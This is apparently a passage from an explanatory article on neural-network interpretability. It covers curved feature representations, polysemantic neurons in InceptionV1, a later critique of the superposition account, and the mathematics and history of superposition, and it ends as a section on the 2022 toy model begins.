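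The researchers also tested whether models use the circle, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 right, and Llama 3 8B got 29. The researchers then moved the activations to a different day's place on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with an average. In the early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as swapping in all the activations from a prompt about the other day, so the circle carried most of the information about the day that the models were using. GPT-2 got only 8 right despite having the circle, which shows that a model may represent something without being able to use it.

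Olah accepted the result and revised the hypothesis. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), he wrote that the definition in *Toy Models* had conflated the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly. To behave linearly, features must combine by addition and become stronger by scaling. A circle can meet both conditions, because each day has its own direction from the centre and moving outwards makes it stronger. Olah thought that most interpretability research could adapt easily to multidimensional features, but that if features didn't behave linearly, researchers would have to go "back to the drawing board" on questions as basic as how to think about weights.

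Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in this sense. In GPT-2 the circles are more like cones, with the radius representing intensity, much as Olah's account predicts. But they found these shapes with sparse autoencoders, which build vectors by scaling fixed directions, so the method may partly explain the cones.

Olah's version would face a more serious problem if a network used length to represent something other than a feature's strength. Lee and colleagues cite a possible case in a GRU, an older type of network that processes a sequence one item at a time. This GRU represents the positions of tokens in concentric layers, like an onion. If the distance from the centre gives a token's position, it can't also give the strength of a feature. But a GRU has no residual stream like a transformer's, so this case tells us little about current language models.

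A language model can represent a quantity along a curve even when a linear probe predicts it accurately. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text, which requires tracking how many characters are in the current line. A linear probe predicted this count with an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect), but the model did not represent it along a single direction. When the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of the variation. Changing the activations within those six dimensions was enough to change whether the model started a new line.

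Representing the 150 counts along a straight line would require huge vectors for the highest counts to keep them all distinguishable. It would also make the count hard to compare with the width of the line of text, because the dot product of two vectors on a single straight line only multiplies their lengths, and the product keeps growing with no natural cutoff. With a curve, the model can rotate the counts so that the dot product peaks when the line of text is nearly full. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would also avoid these problems, but it would take 150 dimensions.

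Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, argue that curves should change how people steer models. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) moved the activations of Llama 3.1 8B from one day of the week to another, either in a straight line or along the curve. The model's answers passed through the days in order along the curve, but in a straight line they jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any day. Distances along the curve also matched differences in the model's answers better than straight-line distances did, with correlations of 0.99 versus 0.89 for days of the week and 0.999 versus 0.36 for people's ages.

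Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* calls the evidence for curved structure "abundant and undeniable". According to a footnote, the article uses "linear" for the view that each concept is a single direction, and other definitions allow curves. The disagreement with Olah is therefore smaller than it looks. These experiments are strong evidence against the assumption that every concept is one direction, but they don't show that features fail to add or scale.

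It is less clear how common curves are. Wurgaft and colleagues chose concepts with a known order. Engels and colleagues searched more widely but found few circles they could interpret, and they couldn't tell whether others were rare or just hard to find. Goodfire's automatic search has since found less obvious cases, including a curve that arranges words by how well they rhyme with "door".

### How much of this superposition needs

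Superposition depends on features adding together. It describes activations as a sum of more directions than there are dimensions, and researchers usually use dot products to calculate how much those directions interfere with each other.

Superposition doesn't require every feature to be linear. A network could represent chief executives nonlinearly and still have more linear features than dimensions. Superposition doesn't need a privileged basis either, since it can occur in the residual stream, which doesn't have one. The privileged basis matters for polysemantic neurons, because without one there are no neurons to have mixed meanings.

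The argument can also do without one-dimensional features. Engels and colleagues restate superposition as

h = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + V₃f₃ + …

where each f is a short list of numbers instead of a single strength, and each V is a small set of directions. A circular feature has two numbers and two directions. The features still add, and there can still be too many of them for all to be perpendicular.

Curves make features harder to count. For the character count, Gurnee and colleagues found ten learned directions, each active over a different range of counts. The representation has six dimensions, so it has more features than dimensions if each direction or each of the 150 counts is treated as a feature, but fewer if the whole curve is treated as one. Gurnee and colleagues consider it valid to describe the representation either as many features or as one. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*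 reports that sparse autoencoders typically divide a curve among several partly shared directions, so the number of directions they learn may overstate the number of distinct features in the network.

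## Neurons that respond to unrelated things

A curve detector responds almost exclusively to curves. It also responds weakly to edges and angles, but *Curve Detectors* treats this as a natural extension of how the network detects curves, not as a second function. Researchers call a neuron monosemantic if it responds to one feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features.

Polysemanticity is something researchers observe in neurons, and superposition is one proposed cause of it, though people sometimes use the two terms interchangeably. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways neurons could be polysemantic without superposition.

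Whether a neuron is polysemantic depends on what counts as unrelated. Some neurons have a single meaning even though they respond to things that look completely different.

### One meaning, many appearances

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) reported that some of the neurons in CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match pictures with captions, respond to a particular public figure or fictional character. The first one they found responds to Spider-Man in costume, drawings of him and images of the word "spider". These pictures share few shapes or colours, but they all relate to the same character, so the neuron has one fairly abstract meaning. Neuroscientists had earlier found similar cells in the human brain, which respond to one person whether the patient sees a photograph or a written name.

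CLIP's behaviour suggests that the model itself uses this grouping. It classifies images partly by reading any text in them, so a written label on an object can make the model misidentify that object.

Other neurons, such as InceptionV1's dog-head neurons, respond to one kind of object from many angles. Olah and colleagues suggest checking a dog-head neuron with a three-dimensional model of a dog's head, which researchers can turn to any angle without changing anything else.

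A neuron can also respond to a visual part that different objects share. A curve detector, for example, may respond to photographs of both clocks and wheels because both contain curves. Someone who listed only the objects might wrongly conclude that the neuron responds to two unrelated things, timekeeping and transport.

*What are polysemantic neurons*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, describes how to check whether the things a neuron responds to share a property. Suppose a neuron fires for cats and cars, and someone proposes that it responds to sleekness. Then it should also fire for other sleek things, such as snakes and ferrets, and the explanation is wrong if it doesn't.

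The weights alone don't show which neurons are polysemantic. A neuron for cats and cars would get input from a pathway for each, just as the neurons for dogs' heads get input from a left-facing and a right-facing pathway. *Zoom In* calls both kinds of neuron "multifaceted" and distinguishes them only by whether the cases are related. Later layers provide a less subjective guide. InceptionV1 can give a dog the same label whichever way it faces, but it has to label cats and cars differently, so if one neuron stands for both, something later in the network has to separate them.

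### The cat-and-car neuron and the car circuit

The best-known polysemantic neuron is unit 55 in layer mixed4e of InceptionV1, or 4e:55. *Feature Visualization* discussed it in 2017. Olah and colleagues later reported in *Zoom In* that it responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and they rejected the idea that these have something in common. The pictures they made to excite the neuron contained a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, "not some subtle shared feature".

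Olah and colleagues relied on a circuit to explain why neurons mix features, since a single odd neuron is little evidence of the reason. Layer mixed4c of InceptionV1 contains a car-detecting neuron that fires when there are windows in the upper part of its view and wheels in the lower part. Its output seemed to go to a number of neurons in the next layer that mainly detect dogs, although that layer could have had its own car detector.

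They took this as a sign that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate", because the network had already told cars and dogs apart. Training had produced a clean car neuron in mixed4c and then, one layer later, combined cars with dogs, so the mixing probably had some benefit. If the network had never told them apart, mixed neurons would be unsurprising, because the two kinds of processing might be so intertwined that training couldn't avoid mixing them.

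*Zoom In* proposed that a network needs fewer neurons if the same ones can represent unrelated things, an arrangement it named superposition. InceptionV1 has to distinguish around a hundred breeds of dog and devotes many neurons to them. If cars and dogs don't appear in the same photograph, the dog neurons can also represent cars, and the network doesn't need separate neurons for cars.

For this to work, later layers must be able to tell what made the dog neurons fire. Suppose a car raises dog neurons 1, 4 and 7 to an activation of 1 each, while any particular dog raises at most two of those three. A later neuron could have a weight of 1 from each of them and a bias of −2:

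- for a car, 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1, so the neuron fires
- for a dog that raises neurons 1 and 4, 1 + 1 + 0 − 2 = 0, so it doesn't

Neurons 1, 4 and 7 together would then represent a car, although each would look like a dog detector that sometimes fires for the wrong thing.

A full demonstration would therefore need a clean car neuron, a layer that spreads the car feature over neurons that also respond to other things, and a later neuron that recovers the car feature from their combination. *Zoom In* describes the first two. It argues that a later neuron could recover the feature, but doesn't describe one that does.

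### Why mixed neurons make weights hard to read

Polysemantic neurons were a serious problem for Olah's group because the group wanted to interpret the weights. A positive weight between two curve detectors is easy to interpret, since it means that a short piece of curve is evidence for a longer one. But suppose that an earlier neuron fires for cat faces and car fronts, a later neuron fires for pets and traffic, and the weight between them is 0.8. The weight could be there because cats are pets, because cars are traffic, or for both reasons. It also makes a cat face count as evidence of traffic. These effects can't be separated, because the network multiplies the earlier neuron's activation by 0.8 whatever caused it.

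Other weights have to cancel any unwanted effect. For example, a neuron that detects a street with no vehicles might have a negative weight to the later neuron. So to understand one weight, a researcher has to understand many others at the same time. Olah and colleagues pointed out that if both neurons have five meanings, the weight between them stands for 5 × 5 = 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. A path through three such neurons has 125 possible interpretations.

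Olah and his collaborators thought researchers could still characterise each case in which a polysemantic neuron fires and trace its circuits to some extent. In the longer run, they hoped either to "unfold" a trained network so that its polysemantic neurons became pure features, or to train networks without any. Much of the later work on sparse autoencoders follows the first idea.

### Cammarata's re-reading

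In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Cammarata, who had found the car circuit with Olah in 2019, rejected the group's interpretation of both examples. Cammarata called the essay's argument a working hypothesis.

On this account, 4e:55 responds to V shapes rather than to cats or cars as such. Leiphone's *推翻一切！* (2026), a Chinese news report whose title means "Overturning everything!", cites as evidence that fox faces, flames, the pointed fronts of cars and the V-shaped jets of water from fireboats all excite the neuron, and that round things, such as balls, wheels and round faces, inhibit it.

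The earlier mistake came from feature visualization. The procedure generates whatever picture activates the neuron most, and because ImageNet is full of cats and dogs, the pictures tend to include whiskers and fur. According to Leiphone, Cammarata's team adjusted the constraints so that the picture excites the neuron in much the same way real photographs do. They also looked at what inhibits the neuron most. In a ReLU network, this requires looking at the total before ReLU is applied, because ReLU turns every negative total into zero. Cammarata had already noticed, while working with Goh and colleagues on CLIP, that these negative totals often have a clear meaning.

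This is the sort of evidence needed for the sleekness test. Fox faces add little, because a fox looks a lot like a cat and the 2017 description of the neuron already included the faces of two types of animal. Flames and jets of water are much better evidence, since they resemble cats and cars only in outline. If the account is right, 4e:55 is no more polysemantic than a curve detector that fires for clocks and wheels.

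But the curve detectors had to pass more tests than this, and some of those tests would also suit 4e:55. If the neuron detects a V, a plain drawing of one should excite it strongly, and rounding off the outline of a cat's face while leaving the eyes and whiskers alone should remove most of the face's effect. The explanation also has to account for cat legs, and for why the neuron doesn't fire for every V-shaped object in ImageNet, if it doesn't. Without tests like these, a V is a more convincing explanation than sleekness, but it is still the kind of pattern that people are good at finding after the fact.

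Cammarata's objection to the car circuit is more damaging to the original argument because it concerns the lack of a later neuron that recovers the car signal. The essay says of the dog neurons that receive this signal that "nothing reads that combination". If no later neuron uses neurons 1, 4 and 7 together to detect cars, the network isn't storing the car feature in them, no matter how strongly cars excite them.

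Leiphone gives a different account of what the "dog" neurons do. The team used automated AI agents to trace the signal and cut connections, and concluded that these neurons respond to objects that are symmetrical and face the camera, such as a dog looking into the lens or a car seen from the front. Visualizations of the neurons had shown dogs because ImageNet contains far more pictures of dogs than of cars.

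Leiphone also says that the car signal continues from these neurons into later circuits for both cars and dogs. This is compatible with the claim that nothing reads the combination, because later car and dog neurons can both use "faces the camera" as one clue among many. In the superposition account, by contrast, the individual clues would be about dogs and only their combination would indicate a car. One way to tell the accounts apart would be to compare how strongly these neurons respond to cars seen from the front and from the side. If Cammarata is right, the side view should excite them much less.

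The car circuit was also the only one of its kind that the group published. Cammarata never saw another, and knows of none that anyone else has published since. A single circuit was always a weak basis for a claim about networks in general, even if the reading of it had been correct. The case for superposition no longer depends on it alone, since *Toy Models of Superposition* studied the effect in networks small enough to understand completely, but studying them doesn't show what InceptionV1 does.

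### Growing by small steps

Cammarata acknowledges that many neurons still respond to things that seem to have nothing in common, and explains most of these cases by "recursive generalization". As training goes on, a neuron comes to respond to things that resemble something it already responds to. It can then extend to things that resemble those, and so on.

One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy". It then came to detect "diy", which contains those letters, and later "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy" but doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the first and last of these stages might reasonably call the neuron polysemantic. Leiphone describes a similar case with images, in which a neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers comes to respond to other yellow things, round things, dogs in fields of flowers and eventually green broccoli.

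The idea first appeared in a subsection of *Multimodal Neurons*, but at that time Cammarata hadn't watched neurons develop during training.

Superposition and recursive generalization make different predictions about which things share a neuron. If a network combines features simply because they rarely occur together, as in superposition, cars could share neurons with dogs, mushrooms or violins, and many arrangements would work about equally well. A researcher could then learn almost nothing from the particular combination. If a neuron comes to respond to new things in small steps, as in recursive generalization, the things that share it should be connected through intermediate cases, and the neuron should respond to those cases too.

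A short chain can connect almost anything. Cats sit on the bonnets of cars, for example, so cats and cars are one step apart. An explanation that allows so many possible links after the fact would be very hard to refute. The idea can be tested against training history, which shows the order in which a neuron came to respond to different things. If the neuron had responded to "do it yourself" before "diy", the proposed chain would be wrong. Researchers can check the order by saving copies of a network at regular points during training. Cammarata reports that the pattern has held in every case examined so far, but it would be more useful to know how often someone who sees only the early copies can predict what a neuron will respond to later.

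Recursive generalization also doesn't remove the difficulty with weights. The neuron sends the same number to the next layer whether the text contained "iy" or "do it yourself", and each weight leading from it applies to both. This is harmless for "diy" and "do it yourself", which should have the same effects, but when the text contains "iy" the network needs other neurons to correct for it. Knowing how the neuron got its meanings makes them much easier to guess than those of an arbitrary mixture, but a researcher who wants to know what a particular weight does still has to work out which meaning matters.

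Cammarata considers why different meanings share a neuron more important than whether the neuron counts as having one meaning or several. That is a sensible priority, but it makes "clean" in the essay's title less strict than "monosemantic". A neuron that responds to rapeseed and broccoli could be clean by Cammarata's standard and polysemantic by the definition in *Zoom In*.

### Retraining InceptionV1

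The essay's most striking result is that between 99% and 100% of the neurons in the last layer of a retrained InceptionV1 are easy to interpret. Cammarata's group had found almost no interpretable neurons in that layer of the original network. Cammarata kept the model size and training data the same but made architectural changes that engineers have adopted since the original to help deep layers learn. The changes weren't meant to make neurons easier to interpret, but the result is close to what Olah and colleagues had hoped for in 2020 when they wrote about training networks without polysemantic neurons.

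Cammarata then trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. They were broadly legible at every size, although the smallest should have been the hardest to read if lack of room makes a network combine unrelated things. The only change was in how broad a category each neuron responded to. A small network might have one neuron for cars of all kinds, where a larger one has separate neurons for many specific kinds of car.

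In a harsher test reported by Leiphone, Cammarata cut mixed3b, the layer with the curve detectors, from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. No connections skip this layer, so all signals had to pass through those ten neurons. All ten were still interpretable. One responded to curves and rings, replacing ten curve detectors that had each responded to a different orientation. Two more responded to round shapes.

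These results are strong evidence against the simplest version of the superposition hypothesis, in which a network uses the same neuron for unrelated things because it has too few neurons. The original and retrained InceptionV1 were the same size and learned from the same images, but only the original had a last layer that couldn't be interpreted. A shortage of neurons can't explain that difference by itself.

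They are weaker evidence about what the original network was doing. The retrained network has different weights, and a change that removes a problem doesn't necessarily reveal what the problem was. For example, residual connections, common in image networks since the end of 2015, add a layer's input to its output, so much of the information about a car can bypass neurons it would otherwise have to pass through in every layer. If residual connections were among the changes, they could have made the last layer legible by relieving the shortage of neurons, and superposition might then have been the right explanation for the original network.

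The better evidence about the original comes from retraining its unmodified architecture. The deep layers were still messy, which suggests that better tools don't fully explain the improvement. Cammarata followed the least legible neurons through training and found them "overgrowing locally" into reasonable neighbouring territory, as recursive generalization predicts. The essay therefore attributes the mess both to the architecture, which made the later layers overflow, and to the weak tools of the time, which made the result look worse than it was. This is a direct test of the rival explanations, although choosing and following individual neurons depends heavily on the researcher's judgment.

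The figure of 99% to 100% also depends on what someone accepts as an easy interpretation, and people can find plausible meanings even in directions chosen at random. The new visualizations may make this easier because they keep the pictures closer to real photographs, and people tend to see a subject in lifelike pictures whether or not the neuron has one. A useful control would be to put random mixtures of neurons through the same procedure without telling the judges which were which. The high score would mean little if the mixtures also seemed easy to interpret, but would be hard to dismiss if they didn't. Chris Potts of Stanford University has called the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary, but other researchers can at least examine the retrained networks.

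Even a perfect score would not show what neurons represent in combination. When one neuron replaces ten curve detectors, the network may lose track of which way a curve faces, or it may keep that information in the relative activations of several neurons that each look like an ordinary detector of something broad. A small network with one neuron for all cars needs other neurons to tell a sports car from a taxi. Some of this is ordinary composition, since a neuron for cars and a neuron for yellow things together suggest a taxi, and neither responds to unrelated things. But ten interpretable neurons could also carry more than ten separate features between them. Looking at the neurons one at a time can't rule that out, so researchers would have to test what later layers recover from all ten together.

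## Superposition defined: more features than dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues say a layer is in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions, as when ten neurons together represent more than ten features. A layer can't have more perpendicular directions than dimensions, so some of the features' directions must overlap. A dot product that reads one of these features also picks up part of the features it overlaps with.

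A layer exhibits superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions, regardless of how many features exist. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a world with ten million features and a layer with 10,000 dimensions. There is superposition if the layer represents a million of those features, but not if it represents only ten.

Elhage and colleagues also give a mathematical test for superposition. They make the feature directions the columns of a matrix W, so WᵀW contains the dot product of every pair of directions. A layer has superposition if WᵀW can't be inverted, which means that at least two different sets of feature strengths produce the same activations. Taken literally, the test also applies to a layer that ignores a feature, since changing that feature's strength doesn't change the activations.

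The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adopts a stricter definition from Prieto and colleagues. Each feature's direction must overlap with at least one other, and a single decoder (a rule for calculating feature strengths from activations) must recover all the features to within a stated error. Directions can overlap even in a layer with more dimensions than features, so the survey separately counts the recoverable features per dimension. A layer holds more features than it has dimensions only when this number is above one.

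Whether a layer counts as representing a feature can depend on which decoders are allowed. Suppose a layer with one dimension stores feature A as +1 and feature B as −1, and each is present in 5% of inputs. A decoder with a ReLU can read positive values as A and negative values as B. It fails only when both are present and cancel out, and it accounts for about 95% of the variation in each feature. The best linear decoder accounts for 50%, however rare the features are. So a poor score from a linear probe doesn't prove that a feature is missing.

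### Mixed neurons, distributed codes and quantum states

Neurons can be polysemantic even when there are no more features than neurons. Suppose two neurons represent French with the direction (0.71, 0.71) and cooking with (0.71, −0.71). Both features change the activations of both neurons, so neither neuron has a single meaning. But the two directions are perpendicular, so rotating the space by 45 degrees would give each feature its own axis without losing information. Mixed responses alone therefore don't show that a network has too few neurons for its features. Training can mix features for other reasons.

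The reverse implication does hold. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, at least some of the neurons must respond to more than one feature, even if some of those responses are weak.

Superposition is also narrower than distributed representation, the general idea that a pattern over many neurons represents something. In the example of French and cooking, both neurons help represent both features, so the code is fully distributed without superposition. Olah argues in his 2023 note that people use "distributed representation" for two competing strategies. One is composition, in which independent features such as colour and shape combine freely, and the other is superposition.

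A layer has a limited number of states, so the more features that can be present together, the fewer features it can represent. Ten neurons that can each be on or off have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. Ten features that can occur in any combination use all of them. If only one feature is ever present at a time, the same neurons have enough states for 1,023 features, plus one state for when none is present. Sparse features lie in between. If at most two are ever present together, ten neurons have enough states for 44 features, because there are 1 + 44 + 946 = 991 possible cases with zero, one or two features present. Having enough states doesn't mean that another layer could easily read the features, though.

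The word "superposition" comes from physics, where it means a sum of waves or states. A quantum system can be in a weighted sum of two states, such as spin up and spin down, and measuring it gives one or the other. A network's activations are ordinary numbers that researchers can read without disturbing them. Superposition in Olah's sense also requires more features than dimensions. The two spin states don't meet this requirement because they are perpendicular in the mathematical description, so there are no more states than dimensions. The French recipe with activations (2.6, 1.8) doesn't meet it either, since it was a sum of two perpendicular features in a two-dimensional space.

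### Among neurons or in the residual stream

In a transformer, superposition could occur among the neurons of an MLP layer, in the residual stream, or in both. Superposition among neurons makes some of them polysemantic. Superposition in the residual stream, which has no neurons, means that the vectors that layers add to the stream overlap, so a layer that reads one vector also picks up parts of others.

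The residual stream can have superposition even if every neuron responds to only one feature. Suppose a model has 1,000 dimensions in its residual stream and 12 MLP layers of 4,000 neurons each. If each neuron responds to one feature that no other neuron shares, and adds its own vector to the stream, the neurons write 48,000 features into 1,000 dimensions. The stream has superposition as long as later layers can recover those features.

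The smallest version of GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a residual stream of 768 dimensions. If each token counts as a feature, the tokens alone give about 65 features per dimension. This is a mild case of superposition, because each position in the text starts with only one token.

Evidence about neurons therefore doesn't settle how many features the residual stream holds. Cammarata rejects superposition as the explanation for the best-known mixed neurons in InceptionV1, which has no residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, report that individual neurons in a language model add two unrelated concepts to the stream at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Both claims could be right, and the stream could still hold many more features than it has dimensions.

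### Nearly perpendicular directions

At most two directions in a plane can be perpendicular to each other, and at most three in ordinary space. A space with d dimensions can have at most d perpendicular directions. But if the directions only need to be nearly perpendicular, the number that fit grows exponentially with d.

Two random directions in a space with many dimensions are usually nearly perpendicular. In d dimensions, the dot product of two random vectors of length 1 is a sum of d small products. About half are positive and half negative, so they mostly cancel, and the sum is typically about 1/√d in size. When d is 1,000, that is 0.032, which corresponds to an angle within two degrees of a right angle.

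Large overlaps are very rare. The chance that a pair has an overlap bigger than some tolerance δ falls at least as fast as e^(−dδ²/2), apart from a constant factor, while the number of pairs grows only with the square of the number of directions. We can therefore choose about

n = e^(dδ²/4)

random directions before any pair is likely to exceed the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.2, this gives about 22,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions and about 485 million in 2,000 dimensions. Doubling the dimensions squares the number of directions.

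For a stricter tolerance, the formula is useful only in a larger space. With a tolerance of 0.1 and 1,000 dimensions, it gives only 12 directions, far fewer than the 1,000 that can be exactly perpendicular. With 10,000 dimensions, it gives about 72 billion.

Elhage and colleagues point to the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma (1984), which shows that any n points can fit into a space whose number of dimensions grows only with the logarithm of n, while the distances between the points stay almost the same. If the points are the origin and the tips of perpendicular arrows drawn from it, the arrows stay nearly perpendicular.

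### How small overlaps add up

A network has to read features when several are present at once, so it isn't enough for each pair of directions to have a small overlap. If w₁ is the direction of feature 1 and x₁ is its strength, the dot product of the activations with w₁ gives

x₁ + x₂(w₁·w₂) + x₃(w₁·w₃) + …

Everything after x₁ is interference. A positive overlap makes feature 1 look stronger than it is, and a negative overlap makes it look weaker.

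Suppose that k other features are active, each with a strength of 1, and that the directions are random. Each feature adds an error of about 1/√d, which is equally likely to be positive or negative. Random errors partly cancel, so their total grows like the distance covered in a random walk, with the square root of the number of steps. The typical error is

√k × 1/√d = √(k/d)

With ten other features active in 1,000 dimensions, the typical interference is √(10/1,000) = 0.1. With 40 it is 0.2, and with 1,000 it is 1, as large as the signal.

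The total number of features affects how often a layer detects a feature that is absent, even though it isn't in this formula. Suppose a layer represents a million features and counts a feature as present when its reading is above 0.5. If ten features are active and the errors follow a bell curve, an absent feature crosses the threshold about three times in ten million. With a million features, this causes a false detection on roughly one input in four. With 20 active features, the typical error is only 0.14, but about 200 absent features cross the threshold on every input.

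The forum post *some costs of superposition* gives a rule of thumb for this limit. The number of features active at once should be below d/(8 ln n), where d is the number of dimensions and n is the total number of features. By this rule, a layer with 1,000 dimensions can represent a million features if no more than nine are active at once.

### Five features in a plane

The smallest examples are easier to check by hand. Elhage and colleagues found that a small network trained on five sparse features could arrange them in two dimensions as a regular pentagon. With directions of length 1, the five features are

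(1, 0), (0.309, 0.951), (−0.809, 0.588), (−0.809, −0.588), (0.309, −0.951)

Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so their dot product is cos 72° = 0.309. Non-neighbouring directions are 144 degrees apart and have a dot product of −0.809. According to Shi and colleagues, the squared dot products of five unit directions in a plane must add up to at least 7.5, counting each pair in both orders. The pentagon reaches this minimum.

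If feature 1 is present alone with a strength of 1, the activations are (1, 0). The five dot products are 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809 and 0.309. ReLU turns the negative ones into zero, but the two neighbours would still seem to be present at 0.309. A bias of −0.309 removes them. The same decoder gives very different results when two features are present:

| Features present, each at strength 1 | Dot products for features 1 to 5 | After the bias of −0.309 and ReLU |
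|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309 | 0.691, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.309, 1.309, −0.5, −1.618, −0.5 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.191, 0.618, 0.191, −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0.309, 0, 0, 0 |

When feature 1 is alone, the decoder identifies it correctly but outputs a strength of 0.691 instead of 1, because the bias lowers every reading. A network can correct for this by making the directions longer. With a length of 1.203 and a bias of −0.447, feature 1 gives 1.447 − 0.447 = 1, and each neighbour gives 0.447 − 0.447 = 0. This is why the directions in the trained pentagons are also longer than 1. But the correction is exact only at full strength, and a feature with a strength of 0.3 is decoded as 0.

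Features 1 and 2 are neighbours, so each raises the other's reading. The decoder in the table happens to give exactly the right strengths here. The version with longer directions, which is accurate when only one feature is active, would overestimate both by about 45%.

The error is much worse when features 1 and 3 are active together. The decoder misses both and detects feature 2, which isn't there. The activations are (0.191, 0.588), exactly what feature 2 would produce alone at a strength of 0.618. If features can have any strength between 0 and 1, no decoder can tell the two cases apart from the activations alone.

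### Why sparsity makes recovery possible

A decoder can still make a good guess by using the fact that features are rare. Suppose each of the five features is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others. Of the inputs that contain any features, 98% contain exactly one, so feature 2 alone is a far more likely explanation than features 1 and 3 together. If each feature were instead present in half of inputs, 81% of inputs would contain two or more, and the pentagon would be almost useless.

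Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics, studies this kind of guess in general. The problem is to recover a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a much shorter list of weighted sums of those numbers. Because there are fewer sums than unknowns, infinitely many long lists would normally fit the sums, but often only one has few enough nonzero entries.

Different lists with at most k nonzero entries always give different sums exactly when no group of at most 2k directions is redundant, meaning that one of them is a weighted sum of the others. If two such lists gave the same sums, subtracting one from the other would leave a list with at most 2k nonzero entries whose sums are all zero, which is possible only if some group of at most 2k directions is redundant. In the pentagon, no two directions are redundant, so a feature that is active alone can always be identified from the sums.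 Any four directions in a plane are redundant, so different pairs of active features can give the same sums.

Finding the unique answer by trying every combination is impractical, since there are about 3 × 10⁵³ ways to choose ten active features out of a million. In 2006, Donoho and, separately, Candès, Tao and colleagues showed that, under suitable conditions, a computer can find the answer efficiently by looking for the list with the smallest total absolute value among all those that fit the sums. This requires a number of dimensions proportional to k log(n/k), where n is the total number of features and k is the number active. For a fixed k, the number of dimensions needed therefore grows only logarithmically with the total number of features.

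A layer of a neural network can't run such a search because it computes only weighted sums followed by a simple nonlinear function. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, calculated that if a fixed linear formula has to recover every feature accurately for every combination of k active features, the number of dimensions must grow almost with k² instead of k. Adding a bias and an activation function doesn't help much. For ten active features out of a million, and leaving out the unknown constants, the formulas give about 115 dimensions for the search and 1,400 for the linear method.

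This condition is stricter than one based on the typical error of √(k/d), because the guarantee of Garg and colleagues also covers the worst combinations of features. Ten errors of 0.032 typically add up to about 0.1, but to 0.32 if they all have the same sign. A network that only has to do well on average can represent more features than this guarantee allows. Even under the stricter condition, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

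Elhage and colleagues point out that the exponential growth assumes k stays the same as features are added. If each feature is present in one input in 10,000, about 100 features are active at a time when there are a million, and about 200 when there are two million. The number of dimensions needed then grows in proportion to the number of features. Superposition can still save many dimensions when features are rare, but a network can't add features of a given frequency without limit.

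### Earlier versions of the idea

Elhage and colleagues wrote that feature superposition "isn't a novel idea", and parts of it are decades old. In the 1980s, Geoffrey Hinton described codes in which each unit responds to a broad range of inputs that overlaps with the ranges of other units. Together, the active units identify an input more precisely than any one of them could. Hinton noted that this works only when the things to be represented are sparse, because the code can't separate many that are close together.

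In 1990, Paul Smolensky proposed a way to represent structures such as sentences as vectors. The method multiplies a vector for each role, such as the subject, by a vector for the word that fills it, and adds up the results. The representation gradually becomes less accurate as the structure grows, much as interference grows with the number of active features.

Compressed sensing assumes that the directions are known, but researchers studying a trained network have to find them as well. This harder problem is called sparse coding. Bruno Olshausen and David Field made it famous in 1996 by looking for a set of patterns that could rebuild small patches of natural photographs using only a few patterns per patch. The patterns they found looked like short edges, similar to what cells in the visual cortex respond to. A year later they extended the work to sets with more patterns than dimensions.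 Neuroscientists usually treat the neurons as the sparse code for an image, but Olah's group treated the neurons' activations as the data and looked for a sparse code behind them.

The closest precursor is *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016), in which Arora, Li and colleagues studied the vectors that represent words with several meanings. They found that the vector for a word such as "tie" is approximately a weighted sum of vectors for its senses, including the piece of clothing, and described the senses as lying in "linear superposition". They used sparse coding to recover about 2,000 basic directions, which they called discourse atoms. *Extending and Improving Wordnet via Unsupervised Word Embeddings* (2017) explains that the method uses more atoms than the vectors have dimensions and builds each word from only five of them. It reports that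 the atoms captured the senses of English words about as well as a competent non-native speaker.

Arora and colleagues therefore had the term, the idea of more directions than dimensions, and a method for recovering those directions four years before *Zoom In*. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Olah's group traces the modern notion of superposition to their work and to that of Gabriel Goh, who extended it to other kinds of vectors. The paper describes the idea as arguably just compressed sensing taken seriously for neural representations.

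But word vectors have no neurons, and a word's vector is the same in every sentence. The weights in the sum reflect how common each sense is in the training text, not which sense is present in a particular input. *Zoom In* applied the idea to a network's activations, which change with the input, and used it to explain why single neurons respond to unrelated things. This kind of mixing could also make a network's weights harder to interpret.

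In compressed sensing, an engineer chooses the directions and the decoder so that recovery will work, but a neural network learns both during training. When Elhage and colleagues began their 2022 experiments, they knew of no clear case in which ordinary training had produced feature superposition, so they looked for one in very small networks.

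## The 2022 toy model: when a small network uses superposition

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of made-up feature strengths into a shorter list and then restore the original.

### How the model works

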